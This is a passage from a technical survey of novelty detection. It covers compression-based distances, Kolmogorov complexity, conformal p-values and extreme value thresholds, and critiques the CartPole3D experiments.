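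The complaint about missing world states is correct, and the framework openly reserves the world-level definition for an oracle. Something can meet that definition even if practitioners cannot check it, just as a bone can be broken when the hospital has no X-ray machine. Observation novelty requires only stored observations and a function for comparing them, not the hidden parts of the world.

Without world states, evaluators cannot count mistakes. In the 2022 experiments, one team introduced the changes and kept their definitions secret while another team built the agent that had to detect them, so the first team could check the second team's answers. Nobody can do this for a camera in ordinary use. The same paper also added the dissimilarity function and threshold that agent novelty had lacked, computed from observations and the agent's own history. These give the agent something to calculate,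 but the result is still only the agent's assessment and can disagree with the oracle's.

### A language without a procedure

Boult and colleagues defend the framework on other grounds. They claim that it makes researchers specify what they might otherwise leave vague, or omit it deliberately. They also say it provides a common language across problems and yields predictions about where novelty will cause difficulty. None of these benefits depends on computing anything, so the framework could be useful even if every complaint above were justified.

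CartPole is the best evidence that having to specify the dissimilarity helps. Once the dissimilarity was written as a formula, anyone could work out that it scores a harmless stronger push and a harmful sideways force alike. Nobody could have found that flaw in a loose statement that the agent detects important changes. But the framework requires only that the function be stated, not justified, and the Tuesday function is as fully specified as the one for CartPole.

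The authors also give two pieces of advice that are hard to follow together. They require a task-dependent function, yet they warn against deciding in advance what matters to a task, because a novel state may affect it in unpredictable ways. Their 2022 agent illustrates the difficulty. Its designers chose 64 variables in anticipation of particular kinds of change, and argued that this was still compatible with the idea of novelty. The agent missed nearly all the changes of two kinds, which the designers had imagined differently from how the evaluators did.

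That episode also shows a limit to the framework's claim to provide a common language. The two teams used the same words for kinds of novelty, but the designers took "interaction" to mean contact between the moving balls and the cart, and later suspected that it should have meant contact among the balls. They didn't know the function that defined the label, because the evaluators withheld it to keep the test blind. Terms such as "ignored" and "imperceptible" are easier to share, because they describe how the verdicts at different levels combine, which is the same in any domain. A researcher can use them to distinguish a sensor that failed to record a change from a program that disregarded one. But two researchers who both report "world novelty" may mean different things by it unless they also publish their functions.

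The predictions are the hardest test of the defence. Boult and colleagues predict that novelty problems become more difficult where the world-level and observation-level assessments disagree. Their example is an input with many possible labels of which the evaluator uses only one, and they expect particular trouble when that label belongs to a physically small part of the scene. An experimenter could check this by comparing error rates for large and small objects, but the world-level and observation-level functions must be fixed before the test. Otherwise, one could look at the results, let $U$ be the set of unseen states on which the agent failed, and choose a world-level function that disagrees with the observation-level one on exactly those states, which would make the prediction come true whatever the agent had done.

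## Could information theory supply one dissimilarity for every domain?

Blumson answered the ugly duckling theorem by weighting properties, but someone still has to choose the weights. Information theory offers a way to set them without considering the domain. Each resemblance between two files is weighted by how much it shortens the description of one file given the other. If this worked, the same function could compare photographs, videos and Monopoly boards, and users of the framework would only have to choose a threshold.

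### The ideal distance

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a file $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have a low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The conditional complexity $K(x|y)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ given $y$ as input. Changing the programming language changes these lengths by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. A language with a built-in word for "grue" can therefore shorten descriptions of grue things by at most that constant.

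The *information distance* between two files, $E(x,y)$, is the larger of $K(x|y)$ and $K(y|x)$. It takes no account of size, which Cilibrasi and Vitanyi, in *Clustering by Compression*, illustrate with genomes. Two mitochondrial genomes of 18,000 bases that differ in 9,000 places are very different, but two nuclear genomes of 3 billion bases that differ in 9,000 places are almost the same. The *normalized information distance* therefore divides by the complexity of the more complex file:

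$$\mathrm{NID}(x,y) = \frac{E(x,y)}{\max\{K(x),\,K(y)\}} .$$

The distance ranges from about 0, for files that determine each other, to about 1, for files with nothing in common. It is universal in the sense that if two files are close according to any computable distance in a very wide class, they are also close according to this one, up to a small error. For files of limited length, this guarantee covers only distances that a very short program can compute.

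To belong to the class, a distance must not put too many files close together. *Nonapproximablity of the Normalized Information Distance* (2009) gives the condition for the version without the denominator, which is that for every $x$

$$\sum_{y \neq x} 2^{-D(x,y)} \le 1 ,$$

and likewise with $x$ and $y$ exchanged. At most $2^d$ other files can then lie within distance $d$ of $x$. *Normalized Information Distance* (2008) describes the class as "most, if not all, distances one may be interested in".

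The condition excludes the Tuesday function as written, because that function puts too many states at distance 0 or 0.1 from each other. But it also excludes the function that a supermarket checkout needs, which puts every photograph of a Granny Smith at distance 0 from every other. The condition allows only one other file at distance 0 from each photograph, so universality guarantees nothing about the comparison that matters for the price.

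The underlying problem is that bits measure the amount of information regardless of its importance. Suppose that 90% of the shortest description of a photograph records random noise from the camera's sensor. A second photograph of the same apple has new noise, which the first does not help to predict, so the two are at least about 0.9 apart. That leaves only about a tenth of the scale for all differences in what photographs show.

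A universal distance can also hide novelties. It is the smallest distance in its class, up to the error, so one strong resemblance of any kind makes two files close. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi write that their method picks out the dominant feature two files share, and that this may not be the one the user had in mind. In photographs from a checkout with a low-noise camera, that feature might be the steel plate of the scale.

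### Why no program can compute it

Suppose a program could compute $K$. Another program could then take a number $n$, go through all files in order and print the first one with a complexity of at least $n$. This second program needs only a fixed amount of code plus roughly $\log n$ bits for the digits of $n$. For large $n$ that total is far less than $n$, so the printed file has a complexity below $n$. This contradicts how the file was chosen, so no program can compute $K$.

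$K$ can be approached from above. A computer can run all programs for longer and longer and keep the shortest one so far that has printed $x$. The length of that program is an estimate that never rises, but nobody can tell when it has stopped falling. The normalized distance cannot be approached from above in this way because it is a ratio of two such quantities, and the ratio can rise or fall as their estimates fall.

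In *The normalized algorithmic information distance can not be approximated*, Bauwens and Blinnikov (2020) prove that no function that can be approached from one side, and hence no computable function, approximates the normalized distance on all inputs to within a fixed error smaller than 1/2. With a suitable programming language, the distance lies between 0 and 1, so always answering 1/2 gives an error of at most 1/2, and no algorithm can guarantee a smaller worst-case error.

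### Compressed file sizes as a substitute

In practice, researchers replace $K(x)$ with $C(x)$, the size of the file after an ordinary compression program such as gzip has shrunk it. Let $x$ be the file with the smaller compressed size, $y$ the other one, and $xy$ the two joined end to end. The *normalized compression distance* is then

$$\mathrm{NCD}(x,y) = \frac{C(xy) - C(x)}{C(y)} .$$

The numerator is the number of extra bytes needed for the second file once the compressor has seen the first. Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas (2026), in *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning*, illustrate this with three short texts: "ababa", "babab" and "abcefg". Their compressed sizes are 4, 4 and 5 bytes. The first two joined together take 5 bytes, because the compressor can reuse the alternating pattern, and their distance is $(5-4)/4 = 0.25$. The first and third joined together take 8 bytes,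 which gives $(8-4)/5 = 0.80$. If "ababa" were the only item on record and the threshold were 0.5, "babab" would be familiar and "abcefg" novel. (The sizes are for illustration. A real gzip file of so short a text would be mostly header.)

The method has worked on very different kinds of data without domain-specific settings. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi used it to build a family tree of 24 species from their mitochondrial genomes, which matched the accepted tree, and to sort 36 pieces of music into pop, jazz and classical with six errors. But these tasks need only relative distances, while the framework compares a distance with a fixed threshold. The distances in their experiments often lay between 0.85 and 1.2, which is a narrow range in which to set a threshold.

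Nobody can work out how far a compression distance is from the ideal one. A better compressor doesn't necessarily bring it closer, because the distance depends on a difference and a ratio of compressed sizes, and the compressor may reduce some of those sizes more than others.

### Compressors on images and encoder features

gzip can reuse only what it has read within the last 32 kilobytes. An uncompressed colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels takes up about 147 kilobytes, so when gzip reaches the second of two such photographs, it has already lost all but roughly the bottom fifth of the first. Each pixel's counterpart is always out of reach. Even two identical copies of a detailed photograph would therefore have a distance near 1, and the checkout would classify a picture as novel with the same picture on record. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi proved that the compression distance meets the metric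 conditions up to a small error, but only for compressors that need hardly more space for two copies of a file than for one. On photographs of this size gzip does not qualify.

A longer window is not enough. The handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard test set, are small enough for gzip's window, but Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas found that joining two of them end to end did not help compression, and classification failed. When they added the images pixel by pixel and compressed the sum, accuracy was up to 88%. Changing such design choices raised accuracy on MNIST by as much as 0.62 over the standard gzip method. But a user who adds pixels is again choosing which differences count, because the method treats pixels in the same position as belonging together. This is sensible for centred digits but less so for fruit that may lie anywhere on a scale.

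Learned compressors do better on images. In *Few-Shot Non-Parametric Learning with Deep Latent Variable Model*, Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2022) trained a generative model on unlabelled images and used it as the compressor. With very few labelled examples, their method beat supervised classifiers on all three image datasets they tried. However, the distance depends on the model's training images, so it is another learned measure rather than a universal one.

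*Neural Normalized Compression Distance and the Disconnect Between Compression and Classification* (Hurwitz, Nicholas and Raff, 2024) found that better compression of text did not consistently go with better classification, whereas Jiang and colleagues had found that the two went together. A small language model compressed the texts of two datasets to about 25% of their size, against roughly 80% for gzip, but it classified more accurately than gzip on one dataset and less accurately on the other. With GPT-2, the compression distance classified better than the Euclidean distance between the model's feature vectors, but the Euclidean distance did far better with OPT, a model of similar size that compresses about equally well. These were tests of classification, so they are only indirect evidence about novelty.

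Compressing the feature vectors themselves with a program like gzip is not promising, because gzip looks for exact repeats. The values 0.7312 and 0.7313 are nearly equal by any ordinary distance, but their stored forms share too few bytes for gzip to reuse. Rounding the numbers first would create repeats, but the result would then depend on how coarse the rounding is.

The amount of computation also grows with the record, because every new input must be compressed together with every stored example. *A Strong Inductive Bias* (2024), which applies gzip to image classification, describes this as manageable when there are few examples. A faster method compresses the whole record once and counts the extra bytes that the new input adds. However, this method no longer finds the nearest earlier state. It amounts to a density model, because short codes correspond to high probabilities.

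### Comparing the agent before and after

In *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty*, Alspector (2021), a co-author of the framework, applies the same theory to the agent instead of its inputs. Alspector proposes measuring how much an agent's internal model has to change before the agent can cope with a novelty. The calculation compares the most compact model that optimal training would give the agent before the novelty with the most compact one that performs well enough afterwards. The *Representation Edit Distance* is the amount of editing that turns the earlier model into the later one, divided by the compressed length of the later one. If the models take 1,000 and 1,250 bits and the edit adds 250 bits, the distance is 250/1,250, or 0.2.

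Alspector suggests the amount of editing may simply be the difference between the two lengths. That works when the agent only adds knowledge. If the agent replaces a 50-bit rule with another 50-bit rule, the difference is zero, even though the agent had to learn the new rule.

Neural networks make this problem worse, because adapting usually changes a network's weights and not its size. Alspector proposes storing the weights at reduced precision, writing the connections and weights as one string of bits, and comparing the strings from before and after adaptation. Counting the changed bits would avoid the zero. But reordering a network's hidden units doesn't affect its behaviour, so two networks trained separately could behave identically and still have very different strings.

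The paper reports no experiments, and its examples are hypothetical, including a knowledge graph about the coronavirus and a curve fitted to points. Computing the distance also requires the adapted model, so it can't be used to flag an input on arrival. For detection, Alspector relies on a mismatch between what the agent predicts and what it observes.

Solaiman and Bhargava (2022), in *Measurement of Novelty Difficulty in Monopoly*, later tried to apply the proposal. They represented the game as a graph of players, properties, dice and their attributes, played it with and without a novelty using the same random seed, and counted the edits between the two graphs at each turn. By this count, changed rents and prices were the easiest of three novelties, and changed positions on the board were the hardest. But no agent had adapted to the novelties, so the edits measured how much the game had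 changed. They also did not check the ranking against how well agents performed. In a second experiment, they tried to train an agent on the graph, but its play got worse after a few thousand episodes and the training had not converged. The paper therefore does not test the central claim that the size of the edit predicts the difficulty of adapting.

An alternative measure of difficulty has been tested more fully and doesn't need an adapted agent. In *Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction*, Nikonova, Xue and colleagues (2022) had 50 randomly acting agents play a clone of Angry Birds with and without each of 12 novelties, and compared the sets of winning action sequences. They sorted the novelties into easy, medium and hard, then ran agents designed to handle novelty. From the results they list, the pass rate fell by an average of about 1 percentage point for easy novelties, 11 for medium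 ones and 19 for hard ones. This order matches the predicted difficulty, but the evidence is modest because each group has only three to five novelties. The measure can be negative, so it isn't a dissimilarity function in the framework's sense, and computing it requires already having the changed game.

### Novelty as the failure of every hypothesis

Prijatelj and colleagues, who merged the framework's separate spaces into one, use information theory differently. They start from an *indicator function*, which returns 1 for items in the known set and 0 for all others. An item is novel if it differs from every member of the set. Suppose the known strings are 0110 and 0011, and a program reads the new string 0101 from left to right. The second digit rules out 0011 and the third rules out 0110, so the program can classify the string as novel after three digits.

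They prove that this procedure always stops for an item outside the known set if the set is finite. If the set is infinite, the procedure may run forever, unless the set has an order or structure that lets the program rule out infinitely many members at once. Exact matching is of little use for photographs, however, because sensor noise makes almost every photograph new.

The theory therefore also covers hypotheses that are random processes. A hypothesis fails when the observations are not typical of it, either because they are too improbable or because they are too probable. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of a hundred flips is all heads, but that sequence is atypical because such a coin should give about ten tails. The observations are probably novel if they are atypical under every hypothesis.

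For this case, Prijatelj and colleagues prove that the number of observations needed to reject every hypothesis has a finite average and finite higher moments, which together determine its distribution. The proof assumes finitely many hypotheses, each with a finite description, and observations from a single process whose statistics stay constant over time and can be recovered from any one long run. A change partway through a stream breaks the assumption of a single, constant process. Only an evaluator who knows the true process can do the exact calculation, so the agent has to use an estimate. The test also needs a warm-up period before its results are reliable, which makes it better suited to detecting a change of supplier at a checkout than the arrival of the first dragon fruit.

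The user still has to supply the dissimilarity measure, the acceptable error, the probability required for a rejection, and the set of hypotheses. For camera input, each hypothesis would have to assign probabilities to whole photographs.

The measure itself has a formal problem. Prijatelj and colleagues describe it as the dissimilarity between two states, but define it as a measure in the mathematical sense, which takes one set and returns a number. The obvious reading is to apply it to the set containing both states. But measures add up over separate parts, so for two different apples $a_1, a_2$ and two different dragon fruits $b_1, b_2$,

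$$D(\{a_1,b_1\}) + D(\{a_2,b_2\}) = D(\{a_1,a_2\}) + D(\{b_1,b_2\}) .$$

If the two apples are within the threshold of each other, and the two dragon fruits are too, then at least one apple must be within the threshold of a dragon fruit. On this reading, no measure can make fruits of the same kind similar while keeping every apple different from every dragon fruit.

One simple repair is to define the measure on pairs of states, which restores the two-argument function of the original framework. Prijatelj and colleagues use a two-argument dissimilarity later, when they define how many observations an identification takes. The other simple repair is to describe each state as a set of features and measure the features that only one of the two states has, much as in Tversky's formula. The user would choose the features and their weights.

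## How can a threshold be set before any novelty has been seen?

Any dissimilarity function returns only a number, and someone has to decide how large that number must be for an input to count as novel. This would be easier with examples of both normal and novel inputs. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026), for instance, deals with cameras that watch for fire. Because pictures of fire exist, its method can pick a threshold that limits how many fires the alarm misses. A shop has no pictures of fruit it has never sold, so it has only *calibration data*, which are known-normal examples held back from training, and the scores they receive.

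The shop can use those scores to estimate how often a given threshold would flag a normal input, but not how often it would catch a novel one, because no novel inputs have been scored yet. Quantiles, conformal p-values and extreme value theory all have this limit. They control the rate of false alarms, but the detection rate depends on how well the dissimilarity function separates novel inputs from normal ones.

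### Why nobody can guarantee detection

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that for practically any novelty score there is a changed source of inputs that the score detects no better than chance. A score reduces a photograph to one number, so many different photographs share a score. Suppose that a photograph and its mirror image always score the same, and that the normal source produces both equally often. A new source that produces only the left-facing version of each photograph has a different distribution of photographs but the same distribution of scores, so the detection rate equals the false positive rate at every threshold.

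The proof uses inputs that the normal source could also have produced, and the framework might not classify any of them as novel. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that learning to detect novelties from normal data can remain impossible even when normal and novel inputs never overlap, because infinitely many boundaries between the two fit any finite set of examples. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) also proves impossibility theorems, but notes that some of the conditions may not hold in practice.

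One of Garov and Chaudhuri's positive results assumes that every novel input lies further than a known distance $\tau$ from every normal input. Their rule calls an input novel if it lies further than $\tau$ from every example on record. This is the framework's observation-level definition, with Euclidean distance as the dissimilarity and $\tau$ as the threshold. The rule never misses a novelty, and its false positive rate falls towards zero as the record grows. However, no fixed number of examples guarantees a low false positive rate in every case, unless the normal inputs all fit into a region of known size. The larger difficulty is that $\tau$ has to be assumed, since a shop with no record of dragon fruit can't measure how far they lie from beetroot.

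Vignotto and Engelke (2018), in *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification*, warn that it can be misleading to hide some of the known fruits and tune the threshold until the program flags them as novel, because the known classes convey no information about the unknown ones. A threshold that separates apples from hidden bananas may be far too high to detect the first nectarine among peaches.

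### A quantile of normal scores

The simplest method is to set the threshold at a high *quantile* of the calibration scores, meaning a value that a chosen share of them fall below. With 1,000 calibration photographs, a threshold that ten of the scores exceed should flag about 1% of normal inputs. The calibration photographs must be separate from the record that the program compares them with, because otherwise each would match itself at a distance of zero.

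With little data, a threshold set at a quantile of the normal scores tends to produce more false positives than intended. For example, if the threshold is the largest of nine normal scores, the false positive rate on those nine is zero, but a tenth normal input has a 1/10 chance of exceeding it, because each of the ten is equally likely to have the highest score. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which describes a failure detector for robots, uses an uncorrected quantile and therefore treats its error level as approximate.

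### Conformal p-values

The correction consists of counting the new input along with the calibration data. Let $s$ be the new score and $s_1,\dots,s_n$ the calibration scores. The *conformal p-value* is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1} .$$

If one of 199 calibration scores is at least as large as the new one, $p$ is 2/200, or 0.01. The program flags the input whenever $p \le \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the false positive rate that the user will tolerate, and for a normal input

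$$\mathbb{P}(p \le \alpha) \le \alpha .$$

The proof extends the argument about the tenth input. The score of a new normal input is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking, so it lands in the top $k$ with probability $k/(n+1)$. Ties can only make false alarms rarer. For a given set of calibration scores, the test is an ordinary threshold. With 199 scores and $\alpha$ at 1%, it flags any input that scores above the second-largest. With fewer than 99 scores, $p$ cannot reach 0.01, so a test at 1% never raises an alarm.

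This argument holds for any encoder and any number of dimensions, which makes the method attractive for learned representations. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) applies it to the scores of a neural network after training, when the network is a fixed function. But the argument also holds for any score, however poor, so a program that assigned scores at random would meet the guarantee and catch only 1% of novelties.

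The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a user might have drawn, but each user has only one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses the known result that the true false-alarm rate follows a beta distribution to show how far it can stray for a particular set. With 100 calibration scores and a target of 10%, the true rate is above 15% for about one set in 18. With 1,600 scores and a target of 1%, it is above 1.5% for about one set in 30. The paper also provides adjusted p-values that are valid for at least 90% of calibration sets. The adjustment makes the test somewhat less sensitive. With 1,000 scores, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

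The ranking argument needs the calibration inputs and the new normal input to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. Calibration photographs taken in August are not exchangeable with photographs taken in December, when the shop stocks other varieties and the afternoons are darker, and neither are successive frames of a video. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes a partial remedy, which gives more weight to the calibration scores of inputs that are more common now than they were during calibration. Weighting cannot help with clementines if the August photographs contain none. For dependent sequences, *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) cites a proof by Oliveira and colleagues that the method still works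 in many cases, with a weaker guarantee.

A false alarm here can still be a novelty in the framework's sense, as with the first example of a rare fruit.

### Extrapolating with extreme value theory

A conformal test that allows one false alarm per million normal inputs needs 999,999 calibration scores. *Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics used to estimate 500-year floods, can work with fewer. It fits a formula to the largest scores and uses it to set a threshold above any score observed so far.

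Its central theorem concerns the maximum of many independent draws from one distribution. If the maximum, suitably rescaled, converges to a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families: Gumbel, Fréchet or reversed Weibull. The upper tail of the original distribution determines which family it is. Heavy tails lead to the Fréchet family, and tails like that of the bell curve lead to the Gumbel. The reversed Weibull arises only if the values have a finite upper bound.

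Boult and colleagues turned to this theory in 2022 to supply the thresholds that the original framework had left open. They fit a Weibull distribution with location $\mu$, scale $\sigma$ and shape $\xi$ to the most extreme normal scores, and then invert it:

$$\delta = \mu + \sigma\,\big(-\ln(1-p)\big)^{1/\xi} .$$

Here $p$ is a chosen probability, not a conformal p-value. With a location of 0, a scale of 0.2, a shape of 2 and $p = 0.99$, the logarithm gives 4.61, its square root is 2.15, and the threshold is 0.43. The fit describes only the extreme scores, so 1% of those scores, not 1% of all normal scores, exceed 0.43. If the extreme scores are the top 100 of 3,000, about one normal input in 3,000 exceeds the threshold.

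The paper's reason for choosing the Weibull is wrong. Boult and colleagues argue that a dissimilarity cannot fall below zero, so its maxima must follow the reversed Weibull. But a lower limit has no bearing on how the largest values behave. Exponential waiting times, for example, are never negative, and their maxima follow the Gumbel distribution. As Vignotto and Engelke state the theorem, the reversed Weibull requires a finite *upper* endpoint. The lower limit of zero does support a Weibull distribution for minima. The paper's formula is also for the ordinary Weibull, which has no upper limit, rather than the reversed Weibull its argument calls for. Boult and colleagues acknowledge that some of their variables, such as velocities, have no obvious maximum and might suit another family, but they kept the Weibull for simplicity and found it effective enough.

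Vignotto and Engelke raise another objection, against an earlier method called the Extreme Value Machine, and it applies here too. The theorem is about the maxima of many separate batches. For the $k$ largest scores in a single batch of $n$, the theory leads to the generalized Pareto distribution. If $u$ is the value that $k$ of the scores exceed, the probability that a normal score $S$ exceeds some higher value $x$ is roughly

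$$\mathbb{P}(S > x) \approx \frac{k}{n}\left(1 + \frac{\gamma\,(x-u)}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\gamma},$$

with a scale $\beta$ and a shape $\gamma$ that the user estimates from the $k$ scores. The shape matters a great deal. Suppose 100 of 3,000 scores exceed 0.30, the scale is 0.05, and the user wants one false alarm per 10,000 normal inputs. The threshold comes to 0.47 if the shape is −0.2, to 0.59 if it is 0 (the limiting case, an exponential tail) and to 0.85 if it is 0.2. With 100 scores, the standard error of the estimated shape is about 0.1, so the same data could easily be compatible with thresholds that differ by tenths. The theory replaces missing data with an assumption about the tail, and the calibration scores can test that assumption only where there are some.

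Fitting a Weibull distribution to the largest distances is still common. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) does this with distances between feature vectors from a neural network.

A better argument for the Weibull starts from the framework's own formula, where the score is the smallest dissimilarity to anything on record and is therefore a minimum with a lower limit of zero. Vignotto and Engelke use this in one of their two methods, which computes the distance from each stored example to its nearest neighbor, fits a Weibull to those distances, and flags a new input if its own nearest distance is improbably large. They tested it on 21 features from thyroid patients, with only healthy people in the training data. The AUROC was 0.897, compared with 0.931 for their other method, which uses the generalized Pareto distribution,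 and 0.912 for the one-class support vector machine, an established novelty detector. However, AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so these figures are not evidence that the fitted thresholds gave the intended false positive rate.

### The CartPole3D study

Boult and colleagues tested their thresholds in CartPole3D, the simulated world with a cart, a pole and bouncing balls. Their detector works in five stages:

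1. Run 3,000 normal trials and record 64 dissimilarities over the first 40 steps of each. Of these, 34 describe the initial positions of objects, 9 their velocities and 21 the errors of a one-step prediction.
2. For each of the 64, fit a Weibull to the 100 most extreme values.
3. At each step of a test episode, convert every dissimilarity into a probability with its Weibull, and add up the 64 probabilities.
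4. Compute the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of these sums over the episode, and compare them with the values $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n$ from normal episodes.
5. Accumulate the result over successive episodes, and raise the alarm once it is high enough.

The comparison in the fourth stage uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. For two bell curves it is

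$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln\frac{\sigma_n}{\sigma_t} + \frac{\sigma_t^2 + (\mu_t-\mu_n)^2}{2\sigma_n^2} - \frac{1}{2} .$$

If the spread is unchanged, the divergence is 0.5 when the mean rises by one standard deviation and 4.5 when it rises by three. Boult and colleagues added the last two stages because the probabilities from a single trial were too noisy to use directly. They stopped recording after 40 steps to keep collisions out of the training data, which contained only about 50. When the pole fell too early for the divergence to be reliable, they raised the probability of novelty after consecutive failures, by an amount they call ad hoc.

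The evaluators, who kept the novelties secret, ran 360 tests of 200 episodes each. A test began with a random number of normal episodes, usually 20 to 40, and every later episode contained the novelty. The tests covered four kinds of novelty at three levels of difficulty, with 30 tests for each combination. "Agent" novelties changed the balls themselves and "action" novelties changed how they moved, for example by making them attack the cart. An alarm before the novelty appeared counted as a false positive, and that test could no longer count as a correct detection.

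For comparison, the team built a second detector that used bell curves instead of Weibulls. At first it raised a false alarm in every test. The table shows its results after the team made it ignore any value within three standard deviations of the mean.

| Kind of novelty | Weibull: false positives | Weibull: detected | Weibull: average delay | Gaussian: false positives | Gaussian: detected | Gaussian: average delay |
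|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0% | 100% | 3.8 episodes | 28% | 72% | 2.7 episodes |
| Action | 0% | 100% | 8.6 episodes | 23% | 77% | 4.9 episodes |
| Relation | 0% | 3% | – | not reported | 0% | – |
| Interaction | 0% | 1% | – | not reported | 0% | – |

Finding no false positives in 360 tests puts the true false-positive rate below about 0.8% with 95% confidence, though only for a normal period of a few dozen episodes. The missed novelties were mostly harmless, since the agent's performance stayed within its normal range in at least 98% of the relation and interaction tests.

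The comparison with the Gaussian detector is harder to interpret. For agent and action novelties, the Gaussian detector's false positives and correct detections add up to 100%, so it always raised an alarm, but sometimes too early. When it was right, it was also quicker than the Weibull detector. A detector with too low a threshold behaves this way, and a stricter cutoff might have closed much of the gap. Boult and colleagues attribute the difference to the Gaussian fitting the data poorly, because walls limit the positions and some other variables have thick tails. That is plausible, but they didn't compare the two detectors at equal strictness.

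The study also didn't test the inverted Weibull formula by itself, since the alarm depended on the divergence, the accumulation and the ad hoc increase too. The detector used positions and velocities, not images. People had chosen its 64 quantities for their meaning, but nobody chooses what each entry in an encoder's feature vector represents.

### Repeated testing

The noise that forced Boult and colleagues to accumulate evidence is a general problem. A false positive rate of 1% per step sounds low, but over 200 independent steps the chance of at least one false alarm is

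$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87 .$$

False alarms also accumulate across variables. If each of 64 independent dissimilarities had its own threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate, a normal step would trigger at least one false alarm 47% of the time. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) sets conformal thresholds for three detectors and notes that these thresholds give no joint guarantee.

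Real steps are not independent. Each resembles the one before, so false alarms tend to cluster, and the chance of at least one in an episode is usually below 87%. Single steps are not enough to work out how far below. If steps were independent, lowering the chance to 1% per episode would require a rate of about 0.005% per step, which takes nearly 20,000 calibration scores and makes the test less sensitive.

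If the data come in episodes, it is better to calibrate on whole episodes by recording the highest score in each normal episode and setting the threshold from those maxima. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) calibrates on complete robot runs, which bounds the chance of any false alarm during a new normal run. The steps within a run may depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are exchangeable. 99 normal runs are enough to bound that chance at 1%.

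A checkout has no episodes, but it could review a day's photographs together and limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. The usual procedure, named after Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the $m$ p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $k\alpha/m$, and flags the $k$ smallest. Bates and colleagues prove that the limit holds for conformal p-values, on average over calibration sets, even though they all depend on the same calibration data. Flagging only one photograph out of 1,000 with a 10% limit requires a p-value of 0.0001 or less, and hence at least 9,999 calibration scores.

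To detect a lasting change, a detector can accumulate evidence across inputs, as in CartPole3D, but with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe *conformal martingales*, which track this evidence as a single number. One version starts at 1 and multiplies the number by $0.5/\sqrt{p}$ after each input, so a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5 and a p-value of 1 halves it. In a normal stream the factor averages 1, so the chance that the number ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the stream runs. Three p-values of 0.01 at the start bring it to 125. A single dragon fruit would need a p-value of 0.000025 to raise it from 1 to 100.

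This bound requires each p-value to be valid given all the earlier ones, and a fixed calibration set doesn't ensure that. Bates and colleagues examine a related shortcut, pooling conformal p-values with Fisher's test, a classical method for independent p-values. With a large calibration set and three times as many new inputs, the false alarm rate is 20.5% instead of the intended 5%.

### A growing record

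Each of these thresholds is set for a record of a particular size, but the framework's record keeps growing. In $d$ dimensions, a record of $n$ examples is expected to contain about $n f c\,r^d$ of them within a small distance $r$ of a new input, where $f$ is the density of normal data there and $c$ depends only on $d$. The distance to the nearest example is roughly the $r$ at which this number reaches 1, so it shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$. Making the record ten times larger cuts this distance by 44% in 4 dimensions and by 2% in 100.

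The second figure still matters because nearest-neighbour distances vary much less in 100 dimensions. If the density is the same everywhere, the chance that no stored example lies within $r$ is about $e^{-nfc\,r^d}$. A threshold with a 1% false positive rate is then 61% above the median distance in 4 dimensions but only 2% above it in 100. Doubling the record squares the false positive rate in both cases, from 1% to 0.01%. In real data the density varies, and most false alarms come from sparsely covered regions, where the record fills up slowly, so the rate should fall more slowly.

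A user who leaves the threshold alone will therefore get fewer false alarms over time, but will also miss novelties that a stricter threshold would catch. Recalibrating keeps the rate at 1% but lowers the threshold. Suppose the threshold was 0.43 with 10,000 photographs in a 4-dimensional feature space. With 100,000 it would be about 0.24. A pear at a distance of 0.30 from its nearest neighbour would have been familiar before, but is now novel if none of the 90,000 new photographs is closer to it, even though the shop has only added photographs. This can't happen with a fixed function and a fixed threshold, and it shouldn't, because whether two pears differ in price doesn't depend on how much fruit the shop has photographed.

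A growing record also causes problems for conformal p-values, because their guarantee requires the same scoring rule for calibration and new inputs. Calibration scores computed against an earlier, smaller record are too high compared with new scores, so novel inputs get larger p-values than they should until someone recomputes the calibration scores.

If every new input also joins the calibration set, a lasting change gradually becomes part of what counts as normal. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) shows that after $T$ normal inputs and $\ell$ steps into the change, the earlier data carry a weight of $T/(T+\ell)$ in the ranking. With 1,000 inputs before the change, they carry 91% of the weight after 100 more inputs and half after 1,000 more. Under the framework's definition, a single earlier example is enough for the change to count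 as normal.

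## Can distance in a learned feature space serve as the dissimilarity?

No choice of threshold can rescue a poor dissimilarity function. For images, the usual candidate is a distance between the feature vectors of two photographs. Let $z_i$ be the feature vector of the $i$-th photograph on record and $z$ that of the new one. The new state is then an observation novelty if

$$\min_i d(z_i, z) > \delta_o .$$

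Computing the left-hand side means finding the stored vector closest to the new one, which is a standard task called nearest-neighbour search.

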